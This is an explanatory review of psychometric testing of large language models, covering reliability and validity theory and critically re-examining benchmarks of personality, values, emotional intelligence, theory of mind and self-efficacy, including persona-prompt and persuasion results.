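# Psychometric evaluation of large language models: personality, values, emotional intelligence, theory of mind and self-efficacy

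## What a psychological test measures and how a language model takes one

Psychometrics is the science of building tests for psychological attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or extraversion, and working out how far to trust the scores. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also given such tests to large language models, which are neural networks that produce text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. They score the answers much as they would score a person's and interpret the result as a description of the model, for example that it is highly agreeable or that it reasons about other people's beliefs about as well as a young child.

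*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, traces the idea of giving psychological tests to machines to a 1964 program that solved parts of intelligence tests and a 2003 call for a "psychometric AI" that would excel on every established test of mental ability. A language model can attempt almost any test that can be put into words, including personality and values questionnaires that have no right answers. Judging whether the scores mean what they mean for people requires some measurement theory, most of which was developed long before chatbots were tested.

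### Items, keys and the midpoint

A construct is a psychological attribute that researchers infer from responses, and an item is one question or statement in a test. For models, Ye and colleagues deliberately use "construct" to mean only a systematic pattern in the responses, without claiming that there is a mental state behind it.

The Big Five Inventory is the questionnaire that comes up most often. As *Humanizing LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the respondent rates 44 short statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and the tester averages the ratings for each of five traits. Agreeing with "Is helpful and unselfish with others" raises the agreeableness score. "Remains calm in tense situations" belongs to neuroticism, but agreeing with it indicates less neuroticism, so the tester reverses the rating before averaging, changing x to 6 − x. Such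 items are called reverse-keyed, and test builders include them largely to counter acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content.

Suppose a model answers 4 to all ten items on a five-point scale, and five of the items are reverse-keyed. The reversed items are each scored as 6 − 4 = 2, so the average is 3, the midpoint. This score carries no information about the trait, because the model has agreed both that it is talkative and that it is quiet. A model that picked "neither agree nor disagree" every time would also score 3, as would a model with a real mixture of strong tendencies. The midpoint is not a reliable warning sign either, since answering 4 to every item on a scale with three reverse-keyed items out of eight gives an average of 3.25. A model that agrees with everything can therefore appear to score higher on one trait than on another only because the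 scales contain different proportions of reversed items.

The spread of the item scores helps if it is interpreted correctly. After reversal, the string of 4s has a standard deviation of 1, which is large for identical answers. A string of 3s has a standard deviation of 0, because 3 is its own reverse. In *Quantifying AI Psychology*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave the Big Five Inventory to nine models and treated a small standard deviation within a trait as a sign of stable personality. Two small models, Llama3-8b and Mistral-7b, scored 3.00 with a standard deviation of 0.00 on both extraversion and neuroticism, and Li and colleagues credit them with "human-level stability". But those scores are only possible if the models chose the neutral option for every item on both traits. Such answers are consistent, but they provide almost no information about either trait.

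### Five constructs and what counts as an answer

Personality is the lasting pattern of characteristics and behaviour that distinguishes a person. Most studies of models use the Big Five traits: openness (curious, imaginative), conscientiousness (organised, reliable), extraversion (outgoing, assertive), agreeableness (kind, forgiving) and neuroticism (anxious, tense). Alternatives include HEXACO, a six-trait scheme that adds honesty-humility, and the Dark Triad of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Some studies use the popular Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, although Ye and colleagues think it lacks robust validity. Values are lasting beliefs about what matters, and they guide decisions. Studies of values usually draw on Shalom Schwartz's theory, which has ten basic values, such as security, benevolence and power.

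Tests of personality and values concern typical behavior. No answer is marked wrong, and a tester can't detect a false answer from the questionnaire alone. If a model rates itself as highly conscientious but does careless work, the tester can discover this only by looking at the work.

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and knowledge to others, and tests of it have right answers. In the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists devised for children, Sally leaves a ball in a basket and someone moves it while she is away. The respondent is then asked where Sally will look for it. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally does not know that the ball has moved. Harder versions concern what one character believes about another character's belief. Peter Salovey and John Mayer defined emotional intelligence in 1990 as the ability to monitor one's own and others' feelings,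 tell them apart, and use that information in thought and action. Ability-based tests of emotional intelligence present a situation and score the answer against a key. Other tests described as measuring it, such as the Empathy Quotient, use self-ratings, so their scores need the same caution as those from a personality questionnaire. For models, Li and colleagues narrow the definition to recognising, understanding and responding to human emotions, which leaves out awareness of one's own.

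A right answer is stronger evidence than a self-description, but the item may have been in the model's training data, or the model may have relied on a surface cue in the wording. The tester therefore has to argue separately that the ability produced the answer.

Self-efficacy falls somewhere between these. Albert Bandura, the psychologist who introduced the term, used it to mean a person's belief in their capacity to overcome challenges. Li and colleagues reinterpret it as a model's reported confidence, from 0 to 100, that it can handle a given type of user request, such as one that needs live data. This is a self-report, but the tester can check it by sending the model such requests and comparing its stated confidence with how often it succeeds.

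### Turning a model into a respondent

A person can read a questionnaire and answer it directly, but for a model the tester has to write a prompt. The one that Li and colleagues used for the Big Five Inventory first tells the model that it is a helpful assistant. It then says that a characteristic follows which may or may not apply, explains what the numbers 1 to 5 stand for, and tells the model to reply only with one of those numbers. The statement to rate comes last. Without the rule about replying with a number, an instruction-tuned model, one that developers have trained further to follow instructions and act as an assistant, might reply with a paragraph of qualifications. The opening line could influence the model's answers, because it tells the model that it is helpful and one of the statements to rate is about being helpful.

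The model then produces a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. Suppose the probabilities are 0.1 for "3", 0.6 for "4" and 0.3 for "5". Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, the recorded answer is 4 on every run. Under sampling, the program draws an answer at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. Li and colleagues set it to 0.5 as a compromise. A researcher with access to the probabilities can instead compute the expected answer directly, here 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2. The results of these methods can differ by more than rounding. Ye and colleagues cite work on language tasks in which the token probabilities supported different conclusions from the answers that models gave when told to choose.

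Some tests instead ask for open-ended answers, for instance by describing a situation and having the model write what it would do. The text must then be scored by human raters, word lists, a trained classifier or, increasingly, an LLM judge, which is another language model instructed to rate the response.

A person sees all 44 statements in one sitting and may keep later answers consistent with earlier ones. A model can do the same if the whole questionnaire is in one conversation, but not if it receives each statement in a fresh prompt, so the two procedures may give different scores.

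Harder to settle is who the subject is. In a study of 300 people there are 300 subjects. In a study of models there are at least three candidates:

| What counts as one subject | Where the differences between subjects come from | What a score describes |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Training data, size, developer | That model under its default prompt |
| A run of one model | Random sampling | How much the answers vary by chance |
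| A persona (an instruction to answer as a described character) | The descriptions the researcher wrote | How the model plays assigned roles |

Ye and colleagues distinguish between treating a model as a single individual and treating it as a population, with persona prompts producing many simulated respondents. Both approaches are legitimate, but they support different claims. Studies that treat each model as one subject usually have tiny samples. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the conventional 5 percent level. Personas let researchers create as many respondents as they want, but much of the variation among those respondents comes from what the researchers wrote. A persona described as outgoing will probably agree with statements about being outgoing, so the clear correlations that result are evidence that the model can hold a role, but only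 weak evidence about what it is like without one.

### Reliability

Give a respondent the same test twice and the scores will usually differ a little. Classical test theory splits each observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

*On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability* (2025) defines the true score as the average a respondent would reach over endless independent repetitions of the test under identical conditions. The name misleads people, because the theory does not assume that true scores coincide with psychological attributes, as Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom stress in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* (2024). If a model agrees with everything on every occasion, that habit is part of its true score. According to *Part II: On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness of Cronbach’s Alpha*, a true score belongs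 to one respondent, one test and one set of administration conditions. For a model, those conditions include the prompt, so rewording it may change the true score itself rather than just add noise.

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

reliability = σ²(T) / σ²(X) = 1 − σ²(E) / σ²(X)

Reliability is the ratio of true-score variance to observed-score variance, so it depends on differences between respondents. A single respondent has only one true score, which has zero variance. If a researcher runs one model 500 times, all the variation is error and the ratio is 0, however tightly the answers cluster. With greedy decoding there may be no variation at all, which leaves the ratio undefined (0 divided by 0). Reruns show how large the error is, but a reliability coefficient requires several models or personas.

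Nobody can observe T, so researchers estimate reliability from how the items behave. The commonest estimate is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency. For a test of J items,

α = J / (J − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If four items each have variance 1 and every pair has a covariance of 0.4, the item variances add up to 4. The variance of the total is 4 plus twelve covariances of 0.4, or 8.8, and alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/8.8) = 0.73. With no covariance between items, alpha would be 0. Sijtsma and colleagues show that alpha can never exceed the reliability as long as the errors are uncorrelated, and that the proof does not require the items to measure the same thing. A respectable alpha does not show that the items share the construct in the test's title. If the covariances of 0.4 arise only because some respondents agree with statements more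 readily than others, alpha is still 0.73 when all four items run in the same direction. When two are reverse-keyed, the variance of the total drops to 2.4 and alpha falls to −0.89, which reveals the problem.

Li and colleagues use "internal consistency" to mean the standard deviation of one model's item scores within a trait. This is reasonable to report, but it describes a single respondent, so it isn't comparable with Cronbach's alpha from a human sample, which is calculated across many people.

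Parallel-forms reliability is agreement between two equivalent versions of a test. Li and colleagues built a parallel form of a self-efficacy test by reversing its statements. If a model gives 100 to a statement that it can do something, it should give 0 to the statement that it cannot. Shuffling the answer options serves a similar purpose. Inter-rater reliability is agreement between the raters who score open answers. Weighted kappa, a common measure of it, corrects for chance agreement and gives partial credit for near misses. Two LLM judges may agree because they share a bias.

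When people take a test, psychologists usually attribute low reliability to the test, because they assume that the person is fairly stable. Ye and colleagues point out that when a model takes one, the instability may come from either the test or the model.

### Validity and the correction for unreliability

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation of a score. Convergent validity means that two measures of the same construct, such as two extraversion questionnaires, agree. Discriminant validity means that measures of different constructs do not agree too closely. Answers from a respondent who always picks the flattering option (social desirability bias) can show convergent validity but not discriminant validity, because the scores for agreeableness, conscientiousness and calmness all come out high together. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score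 predicts separately measured behaviour, such as a person's job performance or what a model does in another task. When a model's self-report does not match or predict that behaviour, the mismatch is called a self-report–behaviour gap.

Before declaring a gap, one has to allow for noise. *The reliability paradox*, an article on laboratory tasks of self-control, illustrates the general rule that unreliability in two measures lowers the correlation anyone can observe between them. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction in 1904:

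corrected correlation = r_xy / √(r_xx × r_yy)

where r_xy is the observed correlation and r_xx and r_yy are the two reliabilities. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, works with a correlation of 0.38 between self-esteem and perseverance, where the reliabilities are 0.75 and 0.68. The square root of their product is 0.71, and the corrected value is 0.53. Run the other way, the formula gives a ceiling. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9 and a short behavioural task only 0.3, then even a perfect relation between the underlying true scores will show up as a correlation of about 0.52. A weak correlation between what models report and what they do is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also gives the reliability of both measures.

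However, the corrected estimate can still be badly wrong. Another of Moss's examples has an observed correlation of 0.57 and reliabilities of 0.56 and 0.55, which yields a corrected value of 1.03, above the maximum possible correlation of 1. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. When reliabilities are low, the data are often insufficient to determine the size of the relation.

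### Factor structure and measurement invariance

A test's factor structure is how its items group together. Researchers use factor analysis to find sets of items whose scores rise and fall together across respondents, and they posit a common factor behind each set. An item's loading is the strength of its link to the factor. In human data, the items of a Big Five questionnaire should form roughly five groups, one per trait. The analysis needs respondents who differ, so studies of models usually pool many models or put one model through many prompts. The groups may differ from the expected ones. If all the forward-keyed items form one cluster and all the reversed items form another, the answers more likely reflect a habit of agreeing than a trait.

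Measurement invariance means that a test relates to its construct in the same way in two groups, so their scores can be compared fairly. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* sets out the three steps survey researchers use to test for it, applied to a human values scale. Configural invariance requires the same items to measure the same factors in each group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that a one-unit rise in the construct changes the answers by the same amount in both groups. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains that an intercept is the expected answer to an item from someone who is average on the factor. If the configural step fails, the groups' scores cannot be compared. Failure at the last step is easier to overlook. For example, a person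 and a model might be equally agreeable, but the model's training as an assistant might make it rate "Is helpful and unselfish with others" a point higher. Their averages would then differ although the construct does not. Li and colleagues print their models' scores beside the averages of about 3.4 million Americans, with GPT-4 at 4.56 for agreeableness and the human average at 3.78. Concluding that GPT-4 is more agreeable than the average American requires scalar invariance between models and people, which none of the five forms of reliability they check can establish.

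## A thirteen-dataset benchmark and what it found

Early studies mostly gave models one kind of test, such as a personality questionnaire or a set of false belief stories. Li and colleagues tested the same nine models on thirteen datasets and used more than one type of test for some constructs, so their benchmark is a good example of what testing many constructs together can and can't establish. In the first version, posted in 2024, they name six psychological dimensions but don't test the sixth, intelligence. They only discuss how psychometrics could improve existing intelligence tests, mainly through item response theory, which estimates the probability of a right answer from the respondent's ability and the item's difficulty. The abstract of the October 2025 revision names five constructs. The detailed results below are from the 2024 version.

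### Choosing the constructs and the datasets

Li and colleagues included a construct only if it predicts behaviour and is relevant to what a language model does. Astrological signs fail the first criterion because they predict nothing. Emotional variability affects how people act under pressure, but it fails the second because it arises from biological mechanisms that models lack. The ability to understand emotions meets both. However, the researchers applied the first criterion to people's behaviour. Personality qualified because it predicts things like career choices, but it remains an open question whether a model's personality score predicts anything the model does.

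They took the datasets from standard psychological tests, from earlier research on models, and from scenarios of their own:

| Construct | Dataset | Items listed | Answer format | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | Big Five Inventory | 44 | Rating, 1–5 | Script |
| Personality | Short Dark Triad | 12 | Rating, 1–5 | Script |
| Personality | Big Five vignettes | 5 | Open-ended | Two LLM judges |
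| Values | Culture questionnaire | 27 | Rating, 1–7 | Script |
| Values | MoralChoice | 1,767 | Choice of two | Script |
| Values | Human-centred values survey | 228 | Choice of two | Script |
| Emotion | EmoBench, understanding | 200 | Multiple choice | Script |
| Emotion | EmoBench, application | 200 | Multiple choice | Script |
| Theory of mind | False belief tasks | 40 | Choice of two | Script |
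| Theory of mind | Strange stories | 11 | Open-ended | Two LLM judges |
| Theory of mind | Imposing memory | 18 | Yes or no | Script |
| Self-efficacy | Self-efficacy questionnaire | 6 | Rating, 0–100 | Script |
| Self-efficacy | HoneSet | 987 | Open-ended | Two LLM judges, humans if they disagree |

Several of the listed counts conflict with the rest of the paper. The appendix describes 680 ambiguous and 687 unambiguous moral scenarios, for a total of 1,367, and says that HoneSet, a set of user requests, has 930 items. The Dark Triad averages include 2.44 and 2.89, which are possible with nine items per trait but not with four, so the test probably had 27 items. The culture averages are all whole or half numbers, which fits two items for each of nine dimensions, or 18 in total. The agreement figures for the strange stories fit seven stories. These errors don't overturn any result, but they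 do show how little data some scores are based on, since a culture score is the average of two answers and a vignette score depends on one.

The models were ChatGPT, GPT-4, GLM4, Qwen-Turbo, Mistral-7b, Mixtral-8x7b, Mixtral-8x22b, Llama3-8b and Llama3-70b. Newer models have replaced all nine, so the methods are now of more interest than the scores.

### Five checks on consistency

Li and colleagues test their results for five forms of reliability. Three come from psychometrics: internal consistency, which they define as a small spread within a trait; parallel forms reliability; and inter-rater reliability, with GPT-4 and Llama3-70b as the LLM judges. In one pair of parallel forms, they ask a moral question first as "A or B" and then as "do you prefer A over B, yes or no". The other two forms of reliability address weaknesses of language models. Option position robustness means that a model's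 answers stay the same when the options are reordered, and adversarial attack robustness means that they stay the same when the model is given persuasive arguments for the worse option.

To compare two forms of a test with right answers, Li and colleagues mark each answer right or wrong and compute a match rate:

match rate = items with the same mark on both forms / all items

A match rate of 1 means the change never turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, but the model may still have been wrong both times. On one of the false belief tasks, Mistral-7b had a match rate of 1.00 when the options changed places, yet it solved 5 percent of the items. The match rate is also not corrected for chance. A model that guessed at random on two-option items would match itself about half the time, so Mistral-7b's 0.543 across the two wordings of the ambiguous moral dilemmas is barely above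 chance.

A high score can also be unreliable if the match rate is low. Llama3-8b chose the favoured option in all 57 ordinary scenarios of the human-centred values survey, but its match rate after the options were reordered was only 0.70. If both figures cover the same scenarios, it failed to choose the favoured option in about 17 of them after the reordering.

The persuasion check differs from parallel forms, which are supposed to be equivalent, because a persuasive version adds a reason to choose differently. If a model changes its answer, this may reflect its values rather than measurement error.

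### Extraversion on a questionnaire and at a party

The most quoted result is a mismatch between two measures of personality, the Big Five Inventory and a set of five vignettes. Each vignette covers one trait and consists of a short scenario with an open question, which the models answered. In the agreeableness vignette, a housemate has painted your bedroom with leftover paint without asking, and you have to describe how you would feel and what you would do. The two judges rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer fitted a description of the trait, and Li and colleagues averaged the ratings.

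Mixtral-8x7b scored 2.14 for extraversion on the questionnaire. Li and colleagues give its vignette score as 5 in the text and conclude that the model displays opposite traits in the two settings. Their detailed results give the vignette score as 4.0, and as 5.0 only with a persona prompt. The gap is still sizeable, but the vignette hardly distinguishes between models. Seven of the nine scored 4.0 on it, including Mixtral-8x7b and Mixtral-8x22b, which had the lowest and highest questionnaire scores (2.14 and 4.25). Across all nine models, the correlation between the two extraversion scores is about 0.02, though it could easily have been different because seven of the vignette scores are identical. Every model scored 5.0 on the conscientiousness vignette, so no correlation can be computed. That vignette describes a strange smell and a mist in a corridor, and an assistant that advises people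 to leave and call the emergency services will appear conscientious however it responds in other situations.

The prompts also differ. The questionnaire prompt addresses the model as a helpful assistant. The vignette prompt forbids answers that start with "As an AI language model" or "I cannot", and the scenario asks for feelings and actions that are possible only for a person. A model may describe an assistant in the first case and write as a human party guest in the second. The two scores could then differ because they describe different characters, even if both descriptions are accurate.

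Li and colleagues suggest that open-ended answers may reveal a model's underlying patterns more accurately, and they liken the gap between these answers and questionnaire scores to people's tendency to give socially desirable answers on rating scales. Their averages fit that comparison poorly, because on all five traits the vignette average is nearer the socially desirable end than the questionnaire average. For example, the averages are 4.17 against 3.15 for extraversion and 4.61 against 3.51 for openness. The vignettes, which they call "real-world scenarios", record what a model writes about a situation it will never be in, so they are closer to another self-report than to an observation of behaviour.

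The extraversion scale has eight items, but an average of 2.14 is impossible with eight whole-number ratings and possible with seven (15/7). Mixtral-8x7b's averages for conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness also look as if one answer is missing from each. The most likely reason is that the model sometimes failed to give a usable number, but Li and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

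### Stability and the judges

ChatGPT's apparent stability, like that of Llama3-8b and Mistral-7b, came from neutral answers. It too answered 3 to every extraversion item. Li and colleagues single out ChatGPT as having the most stable pattern on the Short Dark Triad, where its scores were 3.00, 2.89 and 2.88, with standard deviations of 0.00, 0.31 and 0.33. A model gets those numbers by answering 3 to everything except one item on narcissism and one on psychopathy. GPT-4's larger spread counts as instability, but its answers were less neutral, with a psychopathy score of 1.44 against a human average of 2.09.

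Li and colleagues measure the judges' agreement on the vignettes with quadratic weighted kappa, which comes down to

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the two ratings) / (the same average if the ratings were paired at random)

They obtained a kappa of 0.86 overall, and between 0.667 and 1.0 for individual models. This is high, but kappa depends on how varied the ratings are. If the judges' average squared difference is 0.2 and pairing their ratings at random would give 1.43, kappa is 0.86. If the answers were more alike and random pairing gave only 0.5, equally close judges would get 0.60. The vignette ratings mix neuroticism, on which most models scored around 2, with traits on which they scored 4 or 5. Part of the agreement may therefore arise because it is easy to judge that a calm answer isn't neurotic, whereas comparing models requires much finer distinctions.

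The two judges are among the nine models tested, so each rated its own answers. Li and colleagues do not report checking the vignette ratings against human raters, so the judges could have agreed on wrong ratings.

### What persona prompts change

Li and colleagues repeated both personality tests with four kinds of persona prompt. The simplest was one sentence, "You are extraverted." A keyword prompt listed six adjectives. For the longest version GPT-4 wrote a paragraph describing such a person, and it also wrote a matching paragraph describing the opposite. The average extraversion scores on the questionnaire were:

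| Prompt | Average extraversion (1–5) |
|---|---|
| No persona | 3.15 |
| One sentence | 3.02 |
| Six adjectives | 4.57 |
| Paragraph | 4.61 |
| Opposite paragraph | 1.64 |

The single sentence had no useful effect on this trait. Given that prompt, GPT-4 answered 3 to every item, which lowered its score from 3.50 to 3.00. The longer prompts moved most models almost to the end of the scale. Mixtral-8x7b, which had appeared introverted, went from 2.14 to 5.00. In the vignettes, even the single sentence raised the average neuroticism score from 2.11 to 4.39, and the paragraph-length prompt raised it to 4.94.

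This shows that a description in the prompt can outweigh a model's default tendency. But the questionnaire results are less informative than they look, because the prompt and the test share vocabulary. The keyword prompt calls the model "assertive", and one of the statements it then rates is "Has an assertive personality." A model can raise its score by repeating what it has just read. Li and colleagues also take the smaller standard deviations as evidence that persona prompts make personality more stable. But a model that always gives the same answer has a standard deviation of zero, whether that answer is 3 or an extreme of the scale.

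Llama3-8b scored 3.50 for extraversion, with a standard deviation of 1.94, both with the six adjectives and with the paragraph. Three of the eight extraversion items are reverse-keyed, so a model that answers 5 to all eight gets a mean of (5 × 5 + 3 × 1) / 8 = 3.50 and the same standard deviation of 1.94. The rise from 3.00 to 3.50 is therefore almost certainly acquiescence, the tendency to agree with items regardless of their content.

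### Moral dilemmas, persuasion and culture

MoralChoice, a survey from earlier research on models' moral beliefs, has an easy half and an ambiguous half. In the easy scenarios, one action is plainly wrong, such as a surgeon making a critical mistake on purpose, and all nine models chose the acceptable action at least 92 percent of the time. In the ambiguous scenarios, both actions are unattractive. For example, you have hit a deer with your car and can either drive away or kill it to end its pain. Li and colleagues treat one action in each ambiguous scenario as closer to common sense. The best model, Mixtral-8x7b, chose that action in 74.3 percent of cases, compared with 65.1 percent for GPT-4 and 30.7 percent for Llama3-8b.

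Li and colleagues take these numbers as evidence that models need better moral discernment. Guessing between two options would produce about 50 percent agreement, so Llama3-8b's 30.7 percent does not look like guessing. Its match rate across the two question wordings was 0.790, which suggests that it fairly consistently preferred the other action. Whether this is a failing depends on the answer key, and they do not explain how anyone decided which of two bad actions common sense favours. Low agreement would be alarming in the easy scenarios, but in the ambiguous ones it may be ordinary moral disagreement.

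They created the human-centred values survey themselves, taking themes such as privacy, human oversight and environmental protection from the European Union's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. GPT-4 generated dilemmas in which a commercial gain conflicts with one of these themes, and they kept 57 after removing weak and repetitive items. GPT-4 then rewrote each scenario three times to make the worse option more tempting, by citing an authority, adding evidence or building a logical argument. The prompt allowed it to invent the references. In one scenario, an AI firm wants to triple its use of power-hungry chips during a regional power shortage, and the rewritten version mentions a Forbes article about the market share that innovative companies win.

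| Model | Ordinary version | Authority | Evidence | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94.7% | 72.8% | 75.4% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4 | 94.7% | 82.5% | 87.7% | 79.8% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 84.2% | 80.7% | 81.6% | 80.7% |
| Llama3-8b | 100.0% | 76.3% | 84.2% | 74.6% |
| Mixtral-8x22b | 98.3% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 87.7% |

ChatGPT's score fell by more than 20 points when the added sentences appealed to authority or logic, and by a little over 19 when they appealed to evidence. This is probably the most practically useful result in the benchmark, because a few added sentences changed how every model answered the same questions. It also shows that the ordinary score alone is a poor guide. Llama3-8b had a perfect score but fell by about 25 points under logical argument, while Qwen-Turbo had the lowest score and hardly moved. These drops should be read with some caution, because the added sentences describe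 real advantages of the worse option if a reader believes them, and a respondent who weighs consequences might reasonably shift a little.

The culture questionnaire is much weaker evidence. It comes from GLOBE, a cross-national research project on culture and leadership. Its statements begin "In this society", but the prompt doesn't name one, so it is hard to know what a model's rating describes. Li and colleagues cite assertiveness, on which ChatGPT scored 5 and Mistral-7b scored 1, as an example of how models vary. But Mistral-7b's averages and standard deviations imply that it scored 1 on fourteen of the eighteen items, so it seems to have tended to pick one number. GPT-4 averaged a middling 4.00 for power distance (the acceptance of unequal power), but its standard deviation of 4.24 means that it scored 1 on one of the two items and 7 on the other.

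### Emotion and theory of mind

On tests with right answers, the models did worse than people on emotional intelligence and very unevenly on theory of mind. The emotional intelligence items come from EmoBench, where people averaged about 70 percent for understanding emotions and 78 percent for applying that understanding. The best model scores were 58.4 percent for understanding (Llama3-70b) and 64.7 percent for application (GPT-4), but current models may score differently. In one application item, Sarah learns that her younger brother is being bullied, and he begs her not to tell their parents. The options include keeping the secret, telling the parents anyway and suggesting that he talk to a teacher or counsellor. The answer key treats one of these as the most effective, although families might well differ on which is best.

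Option order noticeably affected these scores. When Li and colleagues moved the correct answer through positions A to D, Llama3-70b's accuracy on the application test averaged 53.0 percent, with a standard deviation of 12.1 points across positions. That standard deviation is larger than the gap between Llama3-70b and GPT-4.

They tested theory of mind with two adapted false belief tasks of 20 stories each. In an unexpected content story, a bottle labelled "wine" is full of beer, and Mark has read only the label. The model has to say what Mark tells a friend he has found and what he will see when he opens the bottle. It gets credit only if both answers are correct, because a respondent could pass the question about Mark's belief by assuming that characters in such stories are always mistaken. The unexpected transfer stories have the same structure as the Sally-Anne test.

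| Model | Unexpected content | Unexpected transfer | Strange stories | Imposing memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Llama3-70b | 100% | 85.0% | 100% | 88.9% |
| GLM4 | 100% | 50.0% | 96.5% | 88.9% |
| Mixtral-8x22b | 100% | 50.0% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Mistral-7b | 40.0% | 5.0% | 89.5% | 55.6% |

Both false belief tasks test whether a model understands that people can hold false beliefs about things they haven't seen. GLM4 and Mixtral-8x22b solved every content story but only half of the transfer stories. The scores can't show whether these models lacked a general ability to reason about beliefs or found the transfer stories hard for an unrelated reason, such as having to keep track of locations.

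Mistral-7b's results vary even more. It solved 5 percent of the transfer stories but scored 89.5 percent on the strange stories, which ask why a character said something untrue or non-literal. In one, a boy who has broken a vase says the dog did it, and the model has to explain why he said so. The LLM judges compare these open-ended answers with a reference answer, so a fluent account of a familiar situation scores well. The hardest strange story was a double bluff, in which a character tells the truth expecting others to take it for a lie. The imposing memory task uses yes-or-no questions about what one character thinks another believes. Mistral-7b answered 10 of the 18 correctly (55.6 percent), about what guessing would produce.

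Li and colleagues conclude that models behave consistently in tasks that require reasoning and vary more on questions of preference. This is a fair summary of the theory of mind results for GPT-4 and Llama3-70b, but the other models' results depended about as much on the type of task as on the ability it was meant to test.

### Three other ways to build a battery

*Who is ChatGPT?* introduces PsychoBench, a set of thirteen scales from clinical psychology in four groups: personality traits, interpersonal relationships, motivational tests and emotional abilities. Huang (2024) classes the first three groups as personality tests, which have no right answers, and the fourth as an ability test in *On the Humanity of Conversational AI*, a conference presentation of the project. Li and colleagues object that earlier benchmarks of this kind mostly ask models to rate themselves. They also doubt that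 some of the motivational items mean anything for a model, such as "It is easy for me to relax" from a scale of optimism. Partly for this reason, they wrote their own self-efficacy questionnaire about tasks that models actually receive.

Pellert and colleagues, in *AI Psychometrics*, also reuse standard human inventories, but they are more explicit about what the scores might describe. They assume that models pick up traits, "metaphorically speaking", from the personalities, values and biases of the people who wrote the training text. On this view, an inventory is a diagnostic tool for finding the traces those people left in the model. This is a more modest claim than that a model has a personality, but it still needs evidence that the traces affect anything besides questionnaire answers.

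*AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) has 21 rating scales, with 112 subscales and 777 questions. It was used to test GPT-4, GPT-4o, GLM-4-plus, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the tests are self-ratings, including those under "emotional abilities", where one statement is about having tender, concerned feelings for less fortunate people. The most valuable part of the study is its count of refusals. These may be a wider problem, since Li and colleagues' data also has missing answers. When the questions had no special framing, only 70.1 percent of replies were usable on average. The figure was 49.9 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 87.3 percent for Gemini 2.0. Most of the unusable replies were statements that an AI has no feelings or preferences, or that both options have merit.

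The average rose to 90.4 percent when a short framing told the model that it was a respondent in a psychological survey and should answer from its genuine feelings and thoughts. To check whether the framing distorted the scores, Xie and colleagues compared scores with and without it, expressing each difference as a percentage of the scale's maximum. Upward shifts averaged 3.3 percent and downward shifts 2.1 percent, which they consider acceptable. However, the comparison includes only questions that a model answered both with and without the framing, so it doesn't measure how the framing affected the answers it was meant to obtain, which the model would otherwise have refused to give.

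They also gave the scales in Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish, using machine translation with manual spot checks, and compared the scores with the English ones. In 43 of the 112 subscales, scores in at least one language differed from the English scores by 5 to 20.2 percent of the maximum. The largest difference was in Arabic, on a subscale about how far a person's self-worth depends on God's love. Psychopathy scores were more than 11 percent higher in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese than in English. On the Big Five Inventory, no trait moved by as much as 5 percent in any language, or a quarter of a point on its five-point scale.

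Xie and colleagues attribute the differences to the cultures behind the training text in each language. The Arabic result is suggestive, but translation can also change an item's meaning, and they did not test measurement invariance between the versions. Whether language appears to affect a model's extraversion also depends on the test used. In Russian, extraversion rose by 0.8 percent on the Big Five Inventory but by 8.2 percent on the Eysenck questionnaire, an older personality test.

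## Personality questionnaires

Early questionnaire studies compared a model's average scores with people's. In *Who is GPT-3?*, Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022) report what they call the first psychological assessment of GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. They gave it a 60-item HEXACO questionnaire, one item per prompt, and collected 100 answers to each item at ten temperatures, plus a single answer at temperature 0. GPT-3 averaged above the midpoint on all six traits. Its honesty-humility score of 3.75 was well above the averages for male and female college students (3.04 and 3.30) and close to those for a community sample (3.76 and 3.98). Its stated age averaged 27.5, and its stated gender was female about two thirds of the time.

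Miotto and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 scores much as people do, which is true of the average scores but not of the correlations between traits. Honesty-humility and agreeableness correlated at about 0.25 in the human samples and at 0.01 in GPT-3. A correlation near zero was likely given the study's design. No answer could influence another, and only the temperature distinguished one group of runs from the next, so respondents hardly differed in ways that could produce a correlation.

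They also gave GPT-3 a values questionnaire, in which each item describes a person and asks how similar the respondent is to that person. GPT-3 scored above the international human average on all ten values, including tradition and hedonism. These scores may reflect a tendency to claim resemblance, or to choose low numbers, since 1 meant "very much like me".

### The strongest positive results

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, created the missing variation with persona prompts. A peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025, but the details here come from the preprint. Each prompt opened with one of 50 short biographies, with lines such as "I like to remodel homes", and told the model to answer in a way that matched it. The researchers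 combined these with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the rating scale, which gave 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 simulated respondents per model. They used the same 1,250 combinations for every test, so they could pair each respondent's scores across tests.

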